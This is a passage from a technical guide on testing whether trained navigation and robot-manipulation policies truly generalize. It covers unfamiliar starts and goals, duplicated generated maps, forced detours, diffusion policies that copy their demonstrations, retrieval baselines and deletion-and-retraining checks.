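To produce off-policy starts, a tester can let the agent act for a while and then force it to take 10 or 20 random actions. The tester can also have the agent take over partway through a run by a human or another trained agent. If the other agent behaves similarly, it may reach the same states as the agent being tested, so it helps to check that the new starts differ. Unreachable starts require a simulator that lets the tester edit the state directly.

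Witty and colleagues tested all of this on Amidar, a video game in which the player moves along a grid of lines, avoids five enemies and earns reward for each line segment it covers for the first time. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action from the screen image. In one trial they filled in a single segment before play began. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth.

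Across the experiments, the agent did worst when one to four segments were filled in or the player's starting position was moved. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered any segment. It also overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states.

Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each changed game to check whether the changes had simply made the game harder. The new agents earned 90% of the ordinary reward when the player was moved and 77% when segments were filled, so difficulty explains little of the original agent's collapse in those games. But when some enemies were removed, a new agent earned only 14%, so a low score in that game is weak evidence of poor generalization.

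The most effective remedy was to begin each training game with 50 random actions, which nearly doubled the reward both from human starts and in all the games with unreachable starts. *Explore-Go* (2024) suggests why practice in reachable states might help in unreachable ones. If an agent practises only along the best paths, a background colour may coincide with a certain action, and the agent can learn that accidental link. Practising in more states where the same action is correct but the background differs makes the link less useful.

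### When an unfamiliar state hides a good plan

A robot that starts in an unfamiliar corner of room C may head for the correct door and then fall over. Counting only arrivals at the goal would not distinguish this failure from heading for the wrong door.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured how far such problems limit policies trained offline. They compared the policy's action π(s) with the action π*(s) of an expert policy, which stood in for the best possible one:

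$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

They calculated this error on states in the training data, states in held-out recordings from the same source, and states the policy visited during a test. They then let the policies practise in the environment and tracked all three errors. The six tasks included robot mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robot hand.

In many of these tasks, practice reduced the error in the states the policy visited but hardly changed the other two errors. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of the policy's score. Park and colleagues concluded that the policies had often already learned good actions for states like those in the data, and that their main weakness was in the unfamiliar states they reached.

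This evidence is about single actions, not routes. The error measure would also penalize a policy for going left around a pillar when the expert goes right, even if both ways are equally good. Still, the evidence means that a policy that acts well almost everywhere else can fail a trial from a new start.

When a robot fails from an unfamiliar starting position, testers can check in two ways whether it chose a bad route or had trouble moving. They can log which door it heads for first, and they can have a reliable low-level controller carry out the directions the policy chooses. If the robot reaches the goal with that controller, the original problem was moving its body in an unfamiliar position. Moving the robot by hand to a nearby recorded state is less informative, because from there it may only have to repeat a recorded trip.

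Another option is to collect broader data. Park and colleagues added noise to the expert's actions while collecting data for a maze and a robot-hand task. Performance generally improved, even though the recorded actions were worse. Broader data also make some unfamiliar start states familiar, so the tester has to repeat the coverage audit before calling the improvement generalization.

### New goals inside and outside the trained region

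Reaching a goal that lies among trained goals requires interpolation, and reaching one beyond them requires extrapolation. When the data is dense, almost any goal among the trained ones has a near-duplicate, so the tester has to withhold a patch of goals wider than the audit's tolerance to test interpolation. Walls also matter, because getting into a cupboard in the middle of room D may take a move that no recording contains, even though the cupboard has recorded goals on all sides.

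*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested extrapolation with a simulated robot arm and hand. In 9 of the 26 tasks, the starts and goals came from the same region as the training data. In the other 17, the object to be moved, its goal or both lay outside that region. For example, in one group of tasks, all the training data came from the right side of a table and the tests also used the left side.

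The table gives success rates in percent for five of the paper's methods. Each policy was tested on 200 random goals per task, and the rates are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Familiar regions | New regions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with the recorded goals | 59.5 | 21.7 |
| GCSL: imitation with hindsight relabelling | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| CQL with relabelling | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| WGCSL | 88.1 | 62.1 |
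| GOAT, best version | 91.2 | 70.9 |

GCSL is the method of Ghosh and colleagues. WGCSL gives more weight to examples whose recorded action scores highly under a learned value function. GOAT adds weight to examples for which several value functions give different estimates, since such differences suggest that similar examples are rare. CQL gives low values to actions outside the data, and Yang and colleagues think this limits its performance on new goals.

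In two groups of tasks, they varied the side of the object and the side of the goal separately, after training only on the right:

| Object starts | Goal | Pushing, GCSL | Pushing, GOAT | Picking up, GCSL | Picking up, GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 82.1 | 96.2 | 53.4 | 96.5 |
| Right | Left | 40.1 | 75.6 | 20.7 | 87.9 |
| Left | Right | 38.8 | 78.8 | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Left | Left | 35.4 | 75.6 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

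When GCSL pushes the object, its performance drops about as much with a new starting side as with a new goal side. When it picks the object up, nearly all of the drop comes from the new goal. A test that always changed both would not have shown this difference.

A split between near and far goals is harder to interpret than one between left and right, because far goals may be harder even for a policy trained on them. In a sliding task, GOAT's success fell from 77.4% on near goals to 25.1% on far ones, and GCSL's fell from 28.0% to zero. Training a second policy on far goals, as Witty and colleagues did with their changed games, would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

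A simpler experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that these results do not support a claim about new routes. A point moved freely in a plane, and the training goals lay mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lay all around that circle and another of radius 20. Imitation did well on the new goals when the training data came from a clean expert but failed when the data were noisy.

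The best policy in this experiment is to subtract the current position from the goal and move in that direction. A network that has learned this subtraction can head for any goal in the plane without working out a route. On a table without obstacles, reaching a goal on the other side may take little more than that. To test route-finding, the tester could put a barrier between the trained region and the new goals, with a gap away from the straight line between them.

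Plotting success against the distance to the nearest trained goal also helps, because an average over the whole new region mixes goals just across the boundary, which the training data nearly cover, with goals far beyond it.

### New maps

A policy that enters an unfamiliar building without a floor plan can't plan a route until it has explored, so its first trip mostly tests how well it searches. Repeating the trip can show whether it learned anything about the layout.

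Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, built a test around this difference. Their agent saw a maze from a first-person view and had to find a hidden goal. Whenever it did, the program put it back at a random place in the same maze, with the goal unmoved, until 1,200 steps had passed. An agent that remembered the layout should have found the goal faster after the first time. If the agent finds the goal N times, at steps τ₁ to τ_N, the score is

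$$\frac{\text{time to the first find}}{\text{average time between later finds}} = \frac{\tau_1}{(\tau_N-\tau_1)/(N-1)}$$

An agent that finds the goal at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 scores 300/100 = 3, because it took 300 steps to find the goal the first time and 100 steps each time after that. A score near 1 means that finding the goal once didn't help the agent find it faster later.

Dhiman and colleagues trained agents on up to 1,000 random mazes and tested them on 100 others. Rewards on the new mazes rose when the number of training mazes went from 10 to 100, then stayed flat. The agents' scores showed no measurable use of the maze layout. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned an average way of exploring, and that 100 mazes were enough to learn it.

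They also tried two very simple maps, each with two paths to the goal. The agents took the shorter path 50.4% of the time on one map and 42.6% on the other, which is no better than chance.

Unfamiliar layouts can't be the whole explanation for this result, which the paper describes as a failure to transfer to new maps. When Dhiman and colleagues tested the agents on 10 of the 1,000 training mazes, the score was again close to 1, so training on many mazes hadn't taught the agents to use a layout even when they had trained on it. Agents that trained on a single maze did find the goal faster after the first time.

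Five years later, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) got much better results with a different kind of agent, a blind one, in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. Each agent received only its own position and heading and the coordinates of the goal. The agents stopped within 20 cm of the goal in 95.1% of trials in simulated copies of real buildings they had never entered.

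Much of this success came from following walls. Wijmans and colleagues compared the blind agent with a simple rule that heads straight for the goal and, on hitting a wall, follows it to the other side. When they specified whether to turn left or right at each wall, the rule succeeded in every trial. Its paths were less efficient than the blind agent's, with an SPL of 46% against 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera scored 83.0%.

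Still, the blind agents did learn about each building while navigating it. Without memory they almost never succeeded. When Wijmans and colleagues copied the memory of an agent that had finished a trip into a second agent, the second made the same trip much more efficiently, without the first one's detours. Dhiman and colleagues' score also tested a second trip but gave the opposite result. The two results don't directly conflict, because the blind agents received the goal's coordinates and had no images to interpret.

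Testing in a new building, however, doesn't guarantee that a policy can search. Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent in only one building, with fixed coordinates. It memorized the shortest paths and succeeded in every trial there, but failed in every trial elsewhere.

These agents all learned by trial and error. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested policies trained on recordings. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, training on 200 levels per game and testing on 100 new ones. Plain imitation, with no requested outcome, did better on new levels than both the Decision Transformer and the offline methods that learn values.

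The requested return may not explain the Decision Transformer's poor scores on new levels. A transformer that imitated the recordings without a requested return also scored close to plain imitation on the training levels and well below it on new ones. When the researchers trained and tested on a single level, most methods matched the agent that had produced the recordings in most games, so that test alone would not have revealed the poor scores on new levels.

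Mediratta and colleagues ran a similar test in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 398 written requests for training and 500 for testing. Only the requests change, so this tests generalization to new goals. Imitation again performed best, although they didn't run the transformers there.

Training on more levels improved performance on new levels, while adding more data from the same levels didn't. The improvement may have come from variety producing a more general policy, or from the greater chance that a larger training set contains a level resembling a test level. We can't distinguish these explanations from the improvement alone.

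### How generated maps repeat each other

Two random seeds can produce the same map. In the four-room building, each of the four doors can be open or locked, which gives 16 layouts, but only five keep all the rooms connected. A team that trained on 1,000 random connected layouts and tested on 100 new seeds would almost certainly be testing on layouts it had already trained on.

The table shows how fast the risk falls with maze size for mazes without loops, in which exactly one path joins any two cells. The values are for 1,000 training mazes and a generator that picks every maze with equal probability.

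| Grid | Possible mazes | Test mazes with an exact copy in training | Also counting rotated and mirrored copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 192 | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 × 4 | 100,352 | 1% | About 8% |
| 5 × 5 | 557,568,000 | 0.0002% | About 0.001% |

Many generators favour some mazes over others, which makes copies more common on the larger grids than these figures suggest.

A test map can also repeat the part of a training map that a route passes through. If two large mazes differ only in one corner, a trip through the opposite corner is the same in both. Sometimes only the map's appearance is new. Dhiman and colleagues point out that an earlier study of agents in unseen maps had changed the wall textures but kept the geometry.

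When a policy sees only a small part of a maze, its inputs can repeat those from training even in a new maze. Suppose it sees only which sides of its current cell have walls and the direction to the goal as one of eight compass points. Excluding a fully enclosed cell, there are 15 wall patterns, so the policy can receive at most 15 × 8 = 120 different inputs. A few training mazes would contain most of them. Every input in a new maze could then be familiar, and a rule such as taking the opening nearest to the goal's direction would solve many trials.

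A tester can filter generated maps like this:

1. Remove textures and colours from the comparison, unless the claim is about them.
2. Write each map's walls as a string of zeros and ones. Do the same for its rotated and mirrored versions and keep whichever string comes first in alphabetical order. Maps with the same final string are copies, and all copies should go on the same side of the split.
3. For each test trial, take solutions from the training maps whose goals lie at the same distance and direction from the start, and replay them in the test map. If one works, the trial has a near-duplicate, however different the rest of the map may be.
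4. Train a simple classifier on the training maps to predict the correct move from the local view and the direction to the goal. Report separately the trials in which it would make at least one wrong turn. If the policy has a memory, the classifier should receive its recent views as well.

The third step also helps when two maps differ by only one wall. They would look nearly identical in a count of changed walls, even if that wall blocks the only short route. The tester should apply all the steps before seeing the policy's scores and report how many maps and trials each step removed.

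### Changing the dynamics so that the old route fails

A change in dynamics tests for a new route only if the old route stops working. On a waxed floor, a robot may slip if it repeats its recorded actions exactly, but it can still follow the same route with small corrections, so success there is evidence of good control. If a door on the route is locked, corrections can't get the robot through, and it has to find another route.

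Before testing the policy, the tester can check the change in four steps:

1. Replay the matched recording in the unchanged world. It should reach the goal, since otherwise a later failure tells the tester nothing.
2. Replay the same actions after the change. They should fail.
3. Replay the recorded positions as waypoints, with a controller that corrects small errors. This should fail too. The tester should repeat it with any other recording that connects the start and goal, because the data may already contain the detour.
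4. Run a planner in the changed world to make sure that some route still exists and fits within the time limit.

The policy also has to be able to observe the change, and adding an input for the lock isn't enough. If every door was open during training, that input never varied, so the network couldn't learn what it means.

For the four-room team, any detour around a locked door has to use the door between A and C. No recorded trip goes through that door, which would make the test open, so the team records 200 trips between A and C. It also gives the policy a list of the locked doors and repeats some recordings with one door locked. Every recording still stays within two neighbouring rooms.

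After retraining, the team runs 20 trials from A to B under each of three conditions. The detour through C and D requires two joins between recordings.

| Condition | Old trip replayed | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| All doors open | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| D–C door locked | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| A–B door locked | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The D–C door isn't on the way from A to B, so the second row measures how much a lock signal alone disturbs the policy, and the effect is almost zero. In the third row, suppose that 5 of the 14 failed runs ignored the lock and ended at the locked door, while the other 9 entered C but turned back before completing the detour.

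No recording contains any of the six successful trips. But with the A–B door locked, every recorded trip out of A goes to C, so leaving by the correct door doesn't show that the policy had planned the rest of the route. The team should run its goal-blind baseline on these trials too.

### Forced detours in Manhattan

Testers can also disrupt the trip without changing the environment. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with transformers trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southwest". The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and one model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes.

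No origin–destination pair appeared in both the training and test sets. On the held-out pairs, 97% of this model's routes were the shortest possible, which looks like strong evidence that it had learned the map.

However, this split excludes only exact pairs. The training routes average about 38 moves, so each passes through 39 intersections and contains 741 shorter trips, all of which are also shortest routes. The whole training set contains about 2.1 billion trips, while Manhattan has only 21 million possible pairs of intersections. If the trips were spread evenly, each pair would occur about 100 times within the training routes. They are spread unevenly, but many held-out trips must still lie inside a longer training route.

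Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the model's moves with random legal ones. Each move had a fixed chance of being replaced, and the replacement always left a route to the destination. The table shows the percentage of rides that were still valid.

| Chance of a forced move at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 99 |
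| 10% | 8 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 74 |

If each step has a 1% chance of a forced move, about 68% of 38-move rides would have none. The model trained on shortest routes completed 69% of its rides. The estimate is rough because rides vary in length and the completion rate has a standard error of five percentage points, but a single forced move seems to have caused most of the affected rides to fail.

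Another test showed the same weakness. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same moves are open to both. A model whose predictions always reflected this would score 1. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's directions. It contained streets with impossible orientations, and they concluded that the model was far from recovering the real map.

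Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this conclusion for the random-walk model. They could identify the taxi's current position from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the encoded position to match a corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that led from that corner to the destination, which it never did without the edit. The model therefore contains position information and uses it to choose moves.

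According to Beckmann and colleagues, the detours mostly make the model lose track of its position. Repeated forced moves produce rides that are still at least 20 moves from the destination after 60 or more moves, which almost never happens in training. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, success in their harshest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but most of the failures remained. As with the robots in unfamiliar states, the model had learned more than its poor score indicated.

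The same defence doesn't apply to the shortest-route model. Beckmann and colleagues could read its position that accurately at only 12.7% of intersections, and it completed none of their detour rides. Although it did so well on held-out trips, it seems to have a poor internal map, or at least to use one unreliably.

The model may also fail because every training ride followed a shortest route, which makes a ride with a forced move an unfamiliar history even when the taxi's current corner and destination are familiar. To check this, a tester could stop the ride after the forced move and give the model a fresh request starting from the current corner. If the model then found the way, it could produce a route from that corner but couldn't do so in the middle of a disrupted ride.

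## Checking whether the policy is retrieving stored behaviour

Trials with unfamiliar starts, goals and maps show where a policy succeeds, but it may still have succeeded by copying recordings of other trips that happened to fit. A tester can look for copying by comparing what the policy does with what its training recordings contain. There are four ways to do this, listed from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

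1. Measure the distance between the policy's output and its nearest training trajectory.
2. Run a retrieval baseline on the same trials. This is a policy that finds the most similar recorded situation and repeats the actions recorded there.
3. Plot success against each trial's distance from the nearest training trajectory.
4. Delete the nearest trajectories, retrain the policy and test it again.

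Only deleting particular recordings and retraining the policy can show that a success depended on them. The other checks can show at most that copying could explain the success.

### A robot that copies its demonstrations

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that diffusion policies, a popular kind of robot policy, work almost entirely by copying. A diffusion policy removes noise in small steps, like the diffusion planners described earlier, but it generates a short sequence of actions instead of a whole route, based on the latest camera images. The robot carries out the sequence, takes new images and generates another.

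Typical diffusion policies have over 100 million parameters but train on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers usually keep training them after the error on held-out data has started to rise, which is normally a sign of overfitting, yet the policies still work well. One explanation, from He and colleagues, is that the policy matches the current image to the most similar training image and reproduces the actions that went with it, like a lookup table.

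To test this, they trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup. They recorded 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 cup positions spread evenly over the workspace, and left a square in the middle empty. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. It had no separate goal input, so the cup's position in the images served as the goal. After confirming that the policy could reproduce the 30 demonstrations, they ran four kinds of test:

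- They placed the cup between training positions.
- They moved the cup slowly from one training position to another, across the empty square.
- They moved the cup gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left the cup at a training position and changed the scene. They added objects such as a hammer, altered the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

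In all four kinds of test, the policy's output almost exactly reproduced one training sequence. When the cup was between training positions, the output matched one of the four nearest demonstrations, whereas a policy that had learned how actions depend on the cup's position should have blended demonstrations. With a cat or dog in the image, the policy still produced a grasping sequence from its training data, and in scenes this unfamiliar it seemed to default to one or two sequences.

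He and colleagues don't claim that the copied sequence was correct. They report task success only for cups at training positions, so their results don't show how often a copied grasp worked for a cup between those positions.

### Measuring the distance to the nearest recording

He and colleagues measured copying with a similarity score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{s(r,1)}{s(1,2)}$$

Here s(r,1) is the average distance between matched points on the policy's output and the nearest training sequence, and s(1,2) is the distance between that training sequence and the second-nearest one. These invented values show how the score behaves:

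| Output to nearest recording | Nearest to second-nearest recording | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 10 cm | 1 |
| 1 cm | 10 cm | 0.9 |
| 5 cm | 10 cm | 0.5 |
| 4 cm | 40 cm | 0.9 |
| 4 cm | 5 cm | 0.2 |

A perfect copy scores 1, and an output halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. But the score depends on the spacing of the recordings as well as on the policy. An output 4 cm from its nearest recording scores 0.9 when the next recording is 40 cm away and 0.2 when it is 5 cm away. Even at 0.9, the difference can matter, because a gripper that is 4 cm off may miss the cup. Spreading 30 demonstrations over a whole workspace leaves the data sparse, which inflates the score.

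Near-identical demonstrations cause the opposite error. If two demonstrations of the same grasp lie 1 mm apart, an output 2 mm from the nearer one scores −1. He and colleagues avoided this by recording one demonstration per cup position.

It therefore helps to report the distance along with the score. In a revised version of the paper, He and colleagues did this for two simulated tasks with 196 training recordings each. Moving a can between tables had an average score of 0.88 and an average distance of 2.0 mm, while putting a square ring on a peg had an average score of 0.82 and an average distance of 4.4 mm. Those distances are small, so wide spacing can't be the only reason for the high scores.

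Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, use a measure that allows for spacing. They compare the policy with an expert whose recordings were left out of training:

$$R = \frac{\text{average distance from the policy's actions to the nearest training actions}}{\text{average distance from held-out expert actions to the nearest training actions}}$$

Suppose the policy's actions lie 4 cm from the nearest training recording. If new expert recordings also lie 4 cm away, R is 1 and there is no sign of copying. If the new recordings lie 16 cm away, R is 0.25, and the policy stays much closer to its training data than the new expert recordings do.

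A ratio below 1 doesn't prove copying, because human demonstrations vary at random. The average of many demonstrations is closer to each of them than they are to one another. With independent noise in many dimensions, it is closer by a factor of about √2, so a policy that output the average would get a ratio of about 0.7 without copying any single recording.

Sun and colleagues also split 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated threading task into two training sets of 200 and a held-out set of 600, then trained one policy on each training set. Both policies' ratios fell as training continued. When given the same held-out observations and starting noise, the two policies produced actions that first became more alike and later diverged. If the policies had only been averaging out noise, their actions should have stayed similar, so the divergence suggests that each was fitting its own training demonstrations.

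The comparison can also be limited to situations like the current one. *AutoIntervene* (2026), which decides when a human operator should take over from a robot policy, finds the stored images most like the current view, then compares the policy's proposed actions with those stored with the images. It keeps only the best match from each training trajectory so that neighbouring frames from one recording don't fill the list of matches.

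None of these distances can distinguish copying from competence when there is only one good way to act. For example, if a single door connects rooms A and B, every sensible path between them will lie near a recorded path.

### Running a retrieval baseline

The next step is to find out how many trials a policy could solve by copying alone. He et al. built a learned lookup table to do this. They trained a network to give altered copies of the same camera images similar embeddings and different images dissimilar ones. The table stores an embedding for every recorded frame. At run time, the robot finds the stored frame most similar to its current view and follows the recording from there. If the best match is too poor, the system flags the scene as unfamiliar.

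They compared this table with the diffusion policy and with a simpler search that matches images pixel by pixel. These are the results at the training positions:

| Method | Correct demonstration matched | Task completed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-based nearest-neighbour search | 100% | 63.3% | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 2.65 s |
| Learned lookup table | 100% | 100% | 0.009 s |

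A weak retrieval baseline understates how much retrieval can achieve. If a tester had run only the pixel search, the diffusion policy would have won by 37 percentage points, and the tester might have credited the difference to generalization. But the learned lookup table closed the gap with the same 30 demonstrations, even though it could not invent actions.

The pixel search failed even though it had a demonstration for every position tested and matched the correct one every time when given the observations. It may have failed because the robot drifted slightly during its run, so that later images no longer lined up with the stored ones and the search jumped to the wrong moment.

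Before running the baseline on test trials, the tester should run it on trials copied from the training data. If it can't solve those, its matching or its controller needs fixing, and its score on the test trials is weak evidence about the policy.

For a policy that receives a goal, the search has to match the goal as well as the current state:

```
repeat until the trial ends:
    s = current state, g = requested goal
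    find the training trajectory x and steps i < j with the
        smallest value of d(x[i], s) + d(x[j], g)
    carry out the recorded actions from step i,
        stopping after h actions or at step j
```

The distance d can be any distance used in the coverage audit. The number h sets how long the robot follows one recording before searching again. With a large h, it replays a whole trip and can't correct for drift. With a small h, it can correct itself and switch recordings, but it may jump back and forth between two with conflicting actions. The tester should choose d and h on separate trials, with as much effort as went into tuning the policy, and report the best version.

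Retrieval has done well in other control tasks too. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) describes nearest-neighbour imitation as a strong baseline for controlling a four-fingered robot hand when there are few demonstrations. One version matched fingertip and object positions, and another matched embeddings of camera images. *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that nearest-neighbour and related methods have long been competitive on robot benchmarks.

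Some stronger methods combine retrieval with some generalization. Simple nearest-neighbour imitation often averages the actions of several matches, which produces actions that no recording contains. This can fail badly. If one recording passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, the average runs into the pillar. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a network on the nearest recorded states, their actions and how each state differs from the current one, so the network can learn to adjust a recorded action to a new situation. If such a method matches the policy under test, then local adjustment of recorded actions is enough to reach that score, but copying alone may not be. Testers should therefore run a version that only replays single recordings alongside any stronger one.

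As with the goal-blind baselines, a retrieval baseline's success doesn't reveal how the policy under test succeeded.

### How far the lookup account extends

Later work supports the lookup account for diffusion policies trained on small datasets. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) reports that its experiments confirm He and colleagues' finding. It also introduces a policy that recalls stored actions and adds a learned correction, which succeeded in 76.4% of trials. The paper describes this as comparable to a diffusion policy with almost 20 times as many parameters. Smoothly blending all the stored actions gave the correction a better starting point than taking the nearest stored sequence, but the blend was no better when executed without the correction.

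Other policies behave differently on the same data. The 2026 conference version of He and colleagues' *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* adds two comparisons. ACT, a transformer that predicts short action sequences, blended its demonstrations but coped poorly with unfamiliar images. GR00T, a large model already trained extensively on other data, also blended its demonstrations but coped well with unfamiliar images. The paper describes GR00T's behaviour in unfamiliar scenes as a mix of interpolation and memorization. So a tester can't assume that a robot policy copies just because it learned by imitation, or that it generalizes just because it is large.

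The amount of training data also affects how much a model memorizes. In a small demonstration, He and colleagues trained a diffusion model with about 9.5 million parameters on points from the outline of a star. With 20 points, it reproduced only those points, but with 100,000 it reproduced the whole star. They also note that memorization "is not absolute", because a model can blend nearby examples where the data are dense. In the revised version, they say their lookup table probably won't scale well to large datasets.

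One of their supporting arguments now looks too strong. They held out a third of the recordings and found that the validation loss, the error in removing noise from held-out actions, was lowest after about 650 training steps. The policy still reproduced even its training actions badly at that point, so they concluded that overfitting is necessary. But Sun and colleagues point out that this loss often predicts a robot's performance poorly. They instead chose when to stop training by measuring the error between actions sampled from the policy and held-out expert actions. On a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, the policy they chose after 46 passes through the data outperformed the one from pass 200. Stopping at the lowest validation loss may be too early, but that doesn't mean a policy has to memorize as much as possible.

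*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2026) compared generative robot policies, including diffusion policies, on common imitation benchmarks. It found that a simple policy that predicts actions in two steps essentially matched a class of generative policies related to diffusion, so good performance on those tasks doesn't require modelling the full range of recorded actions. The result doesn't show whether the policies copied recorded behaviour, since a simple predictor can also memorize.

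### Plotting success against distance

A policy that copies its recordings should do worse as the gap between a trial and those recordings grows. The coverage audit already stored each trial's gap, so the tester can group the trials by gap and plot the success rates of the policy and the retrieval baseline on the same chart.

The difference between the two curves matters more than the slope of either one, because trials far from the data, like those with far goals, may be harder for any policy. If the policy's curve stays high where the baseline's has fallen, the baseline's kind of copying can't explain the policy's success there. If both fall at the same distance, copying remains a good explanation. Comparing trials of similar length within each group reduces the remaining doubt.

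A flat curve can also be misleading. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (2016) describes a robot hand with a separate policy for each of several orientations of a rod. Each policy worked for orientations near its own, up to the point where the next one took over. Choosing the policy trained for the nearest orientation succeeded in 90.8% of trials across the whole range. A plot of those trials could look nearly flat, because every orientation was close to one with a stored policy. To distinguish replay from generalization, the tester needs trials beyond the distance at which replay works.

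It also matters when the tester measures distance from the training data. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* found that its failures clustered where the robot first touched an object and demonstrations were sparse. The starting positions in such trials may all be close to the training data, so measuring distance only at the start would miss the problem. A second plot can use the largest distance along the robot's path, or the distance at a critical moment such as entering a doorway.

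The curve may also change during training. Sun and colleagues found that, late in training, the error on held-out data rose most for observations with few similar training examples. Average success could keep improving while the policy lost its occasional successes from harder starts. A tester should therefore plot the curve for the version of the policy the claim is about, and for an earlier version if one is available.

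### Deleting the nearest recordings and retraining

The last check deletes recordings and retrains the policy, as for held-out start–goal pairs, but it begins with trials that the policy already solves:

1. Choose a group of trials that the policy solves reliably.
2. Use the coverage audit to find the nearest training trajectories for each trial, and delete them.
3. Run the audit again. Another recording may be almost as close as the deleted ones, so continue until every remaining match is beyond the distance at which replay works.
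4. Make a second dataset by deleting the same number of trajectories at random. They should have similar lengths and come from the same part of the map.
5. Train new policies from scratch on both datasets, with several random seeds each, and run the chosen trials again.

The second dataset controls for the smaller amount of data. If the policy fails only when trained without the trials' nearest neighbours, it depended on them. If it succeeds with both datasets, it doesn't need a near-duplicate for those trials. If it fails with both, the original dataset was too small to lose that many recordings, and the tester should repeat the check with fewer trials and deletions.

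A policy that fails after the neighbours are deleted from its training data wasn't necessarily replaying them, because the deletion may also have removed parts that a stitching policy would need. The graph search described earlier can check for this.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it is more practical to delete the demonstrations near a whole group of trials and retrain once. Poh and colleagues did something similar when they retrained driving models without recordings from the test areas. Sun and colleagues trained two threading policies on separate sets of demonstrations, and the policies' actions later diverged, which also shows an effect of changing the data. But they compared single actions, whereas deleting demonstrations near chosen trials tests whether the robot still reaches its goal.

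### Copied actions can form a new route

A diffusion policy retrieves a short sequence of actions, takes in new images, and retrieves another. He et al. call this reactivity. The next sequence can come from a different recording, so a policy that only replays recorded actions can still produce a trip that nobody recorded.

A policy can stitch together parts of different recordings using only copied actions. Even ten lookups, with two recordings to choose from at each, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, though many would look alike or lead nowhere.

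The reverse can also happen, as on the waxed floor, where a robot may need new corrections to follow a recorded route.

| Actions | Route | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Recorded | Replaying a trip from A to B |
| Copied | New | Joining a trip from A to B with one from B to D |
| New | Recorded | Correcting for a slippery floor on the way from A to B |
| New | New | Going from A to C through the unused door |

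Even on a new route, the similarity score for short sequences can be close to 1. A tester should therefore measure distance over several lengths, from a single action sequence to the whole trip, and compare routes by the doors they pass through. For example, Janner and colleagues' V-shaped plans would look copied if each arm were measured separately, but not if the whole plan were measured.

It also helps to log which recording each sequence matches best. The log shows where the policy switched from one recording to another, and the tester can check whether the requested goal affected the switch.

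Copied actions don't rule out planning either. Before the robot moves, a program could search all the recordings for a series of segments that leads to the goal, then have the robot copy each one. The program would have planned the route without inventing any actions. The baseline in the pseudocode above only picks the best match at each moment. If a policy copies short sequences but still beats that baseline on trials that need several joins, it may be doing something more like the search.

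### Retrieval in the four rooms

The four-room team builds a retrieval baseline from its original 1,000 recordings and first confirms that the baseline can solve trips copied from them. The team then runs the baseline on all 160 trials. The table sorts the results by distance from the nearest recording.

| Distance from nearest recording | Trials | Solved by the policy | Solved by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
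| Up to 10 cm | 70 | 68 | 67 |
| 10–50 cm | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| More than 50 cm | 60 | 24 | 21 |

The baseline solves 94 of the 100 covered trials and 21 of the 60 uncovered ones. The policy solves 96 and 24, respectively. Both do much worse at distances beyond 50 cm.

Suppose the policy and the retrieval baseline both succeed on the same 19 uncovered trials, the policy alone succeeds on five more, and the baseline alone succeeds on another two. If the two were equally good, there would still be about a 23% chance that the policy would solve at least five of the seven trials on which they differ. These results are therefore weak evidence that the policy does more than retrieve stored behaviour.

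All 21 of the baseline's uncovered successes are on trips with one join. The log shows that it usually copies a recording into the middle room and then switches to another that leads to the goal. It never gets from A to C. The recorded place nearest to C that it can reach from A is beside the unused door, so the robot goes there and stops.

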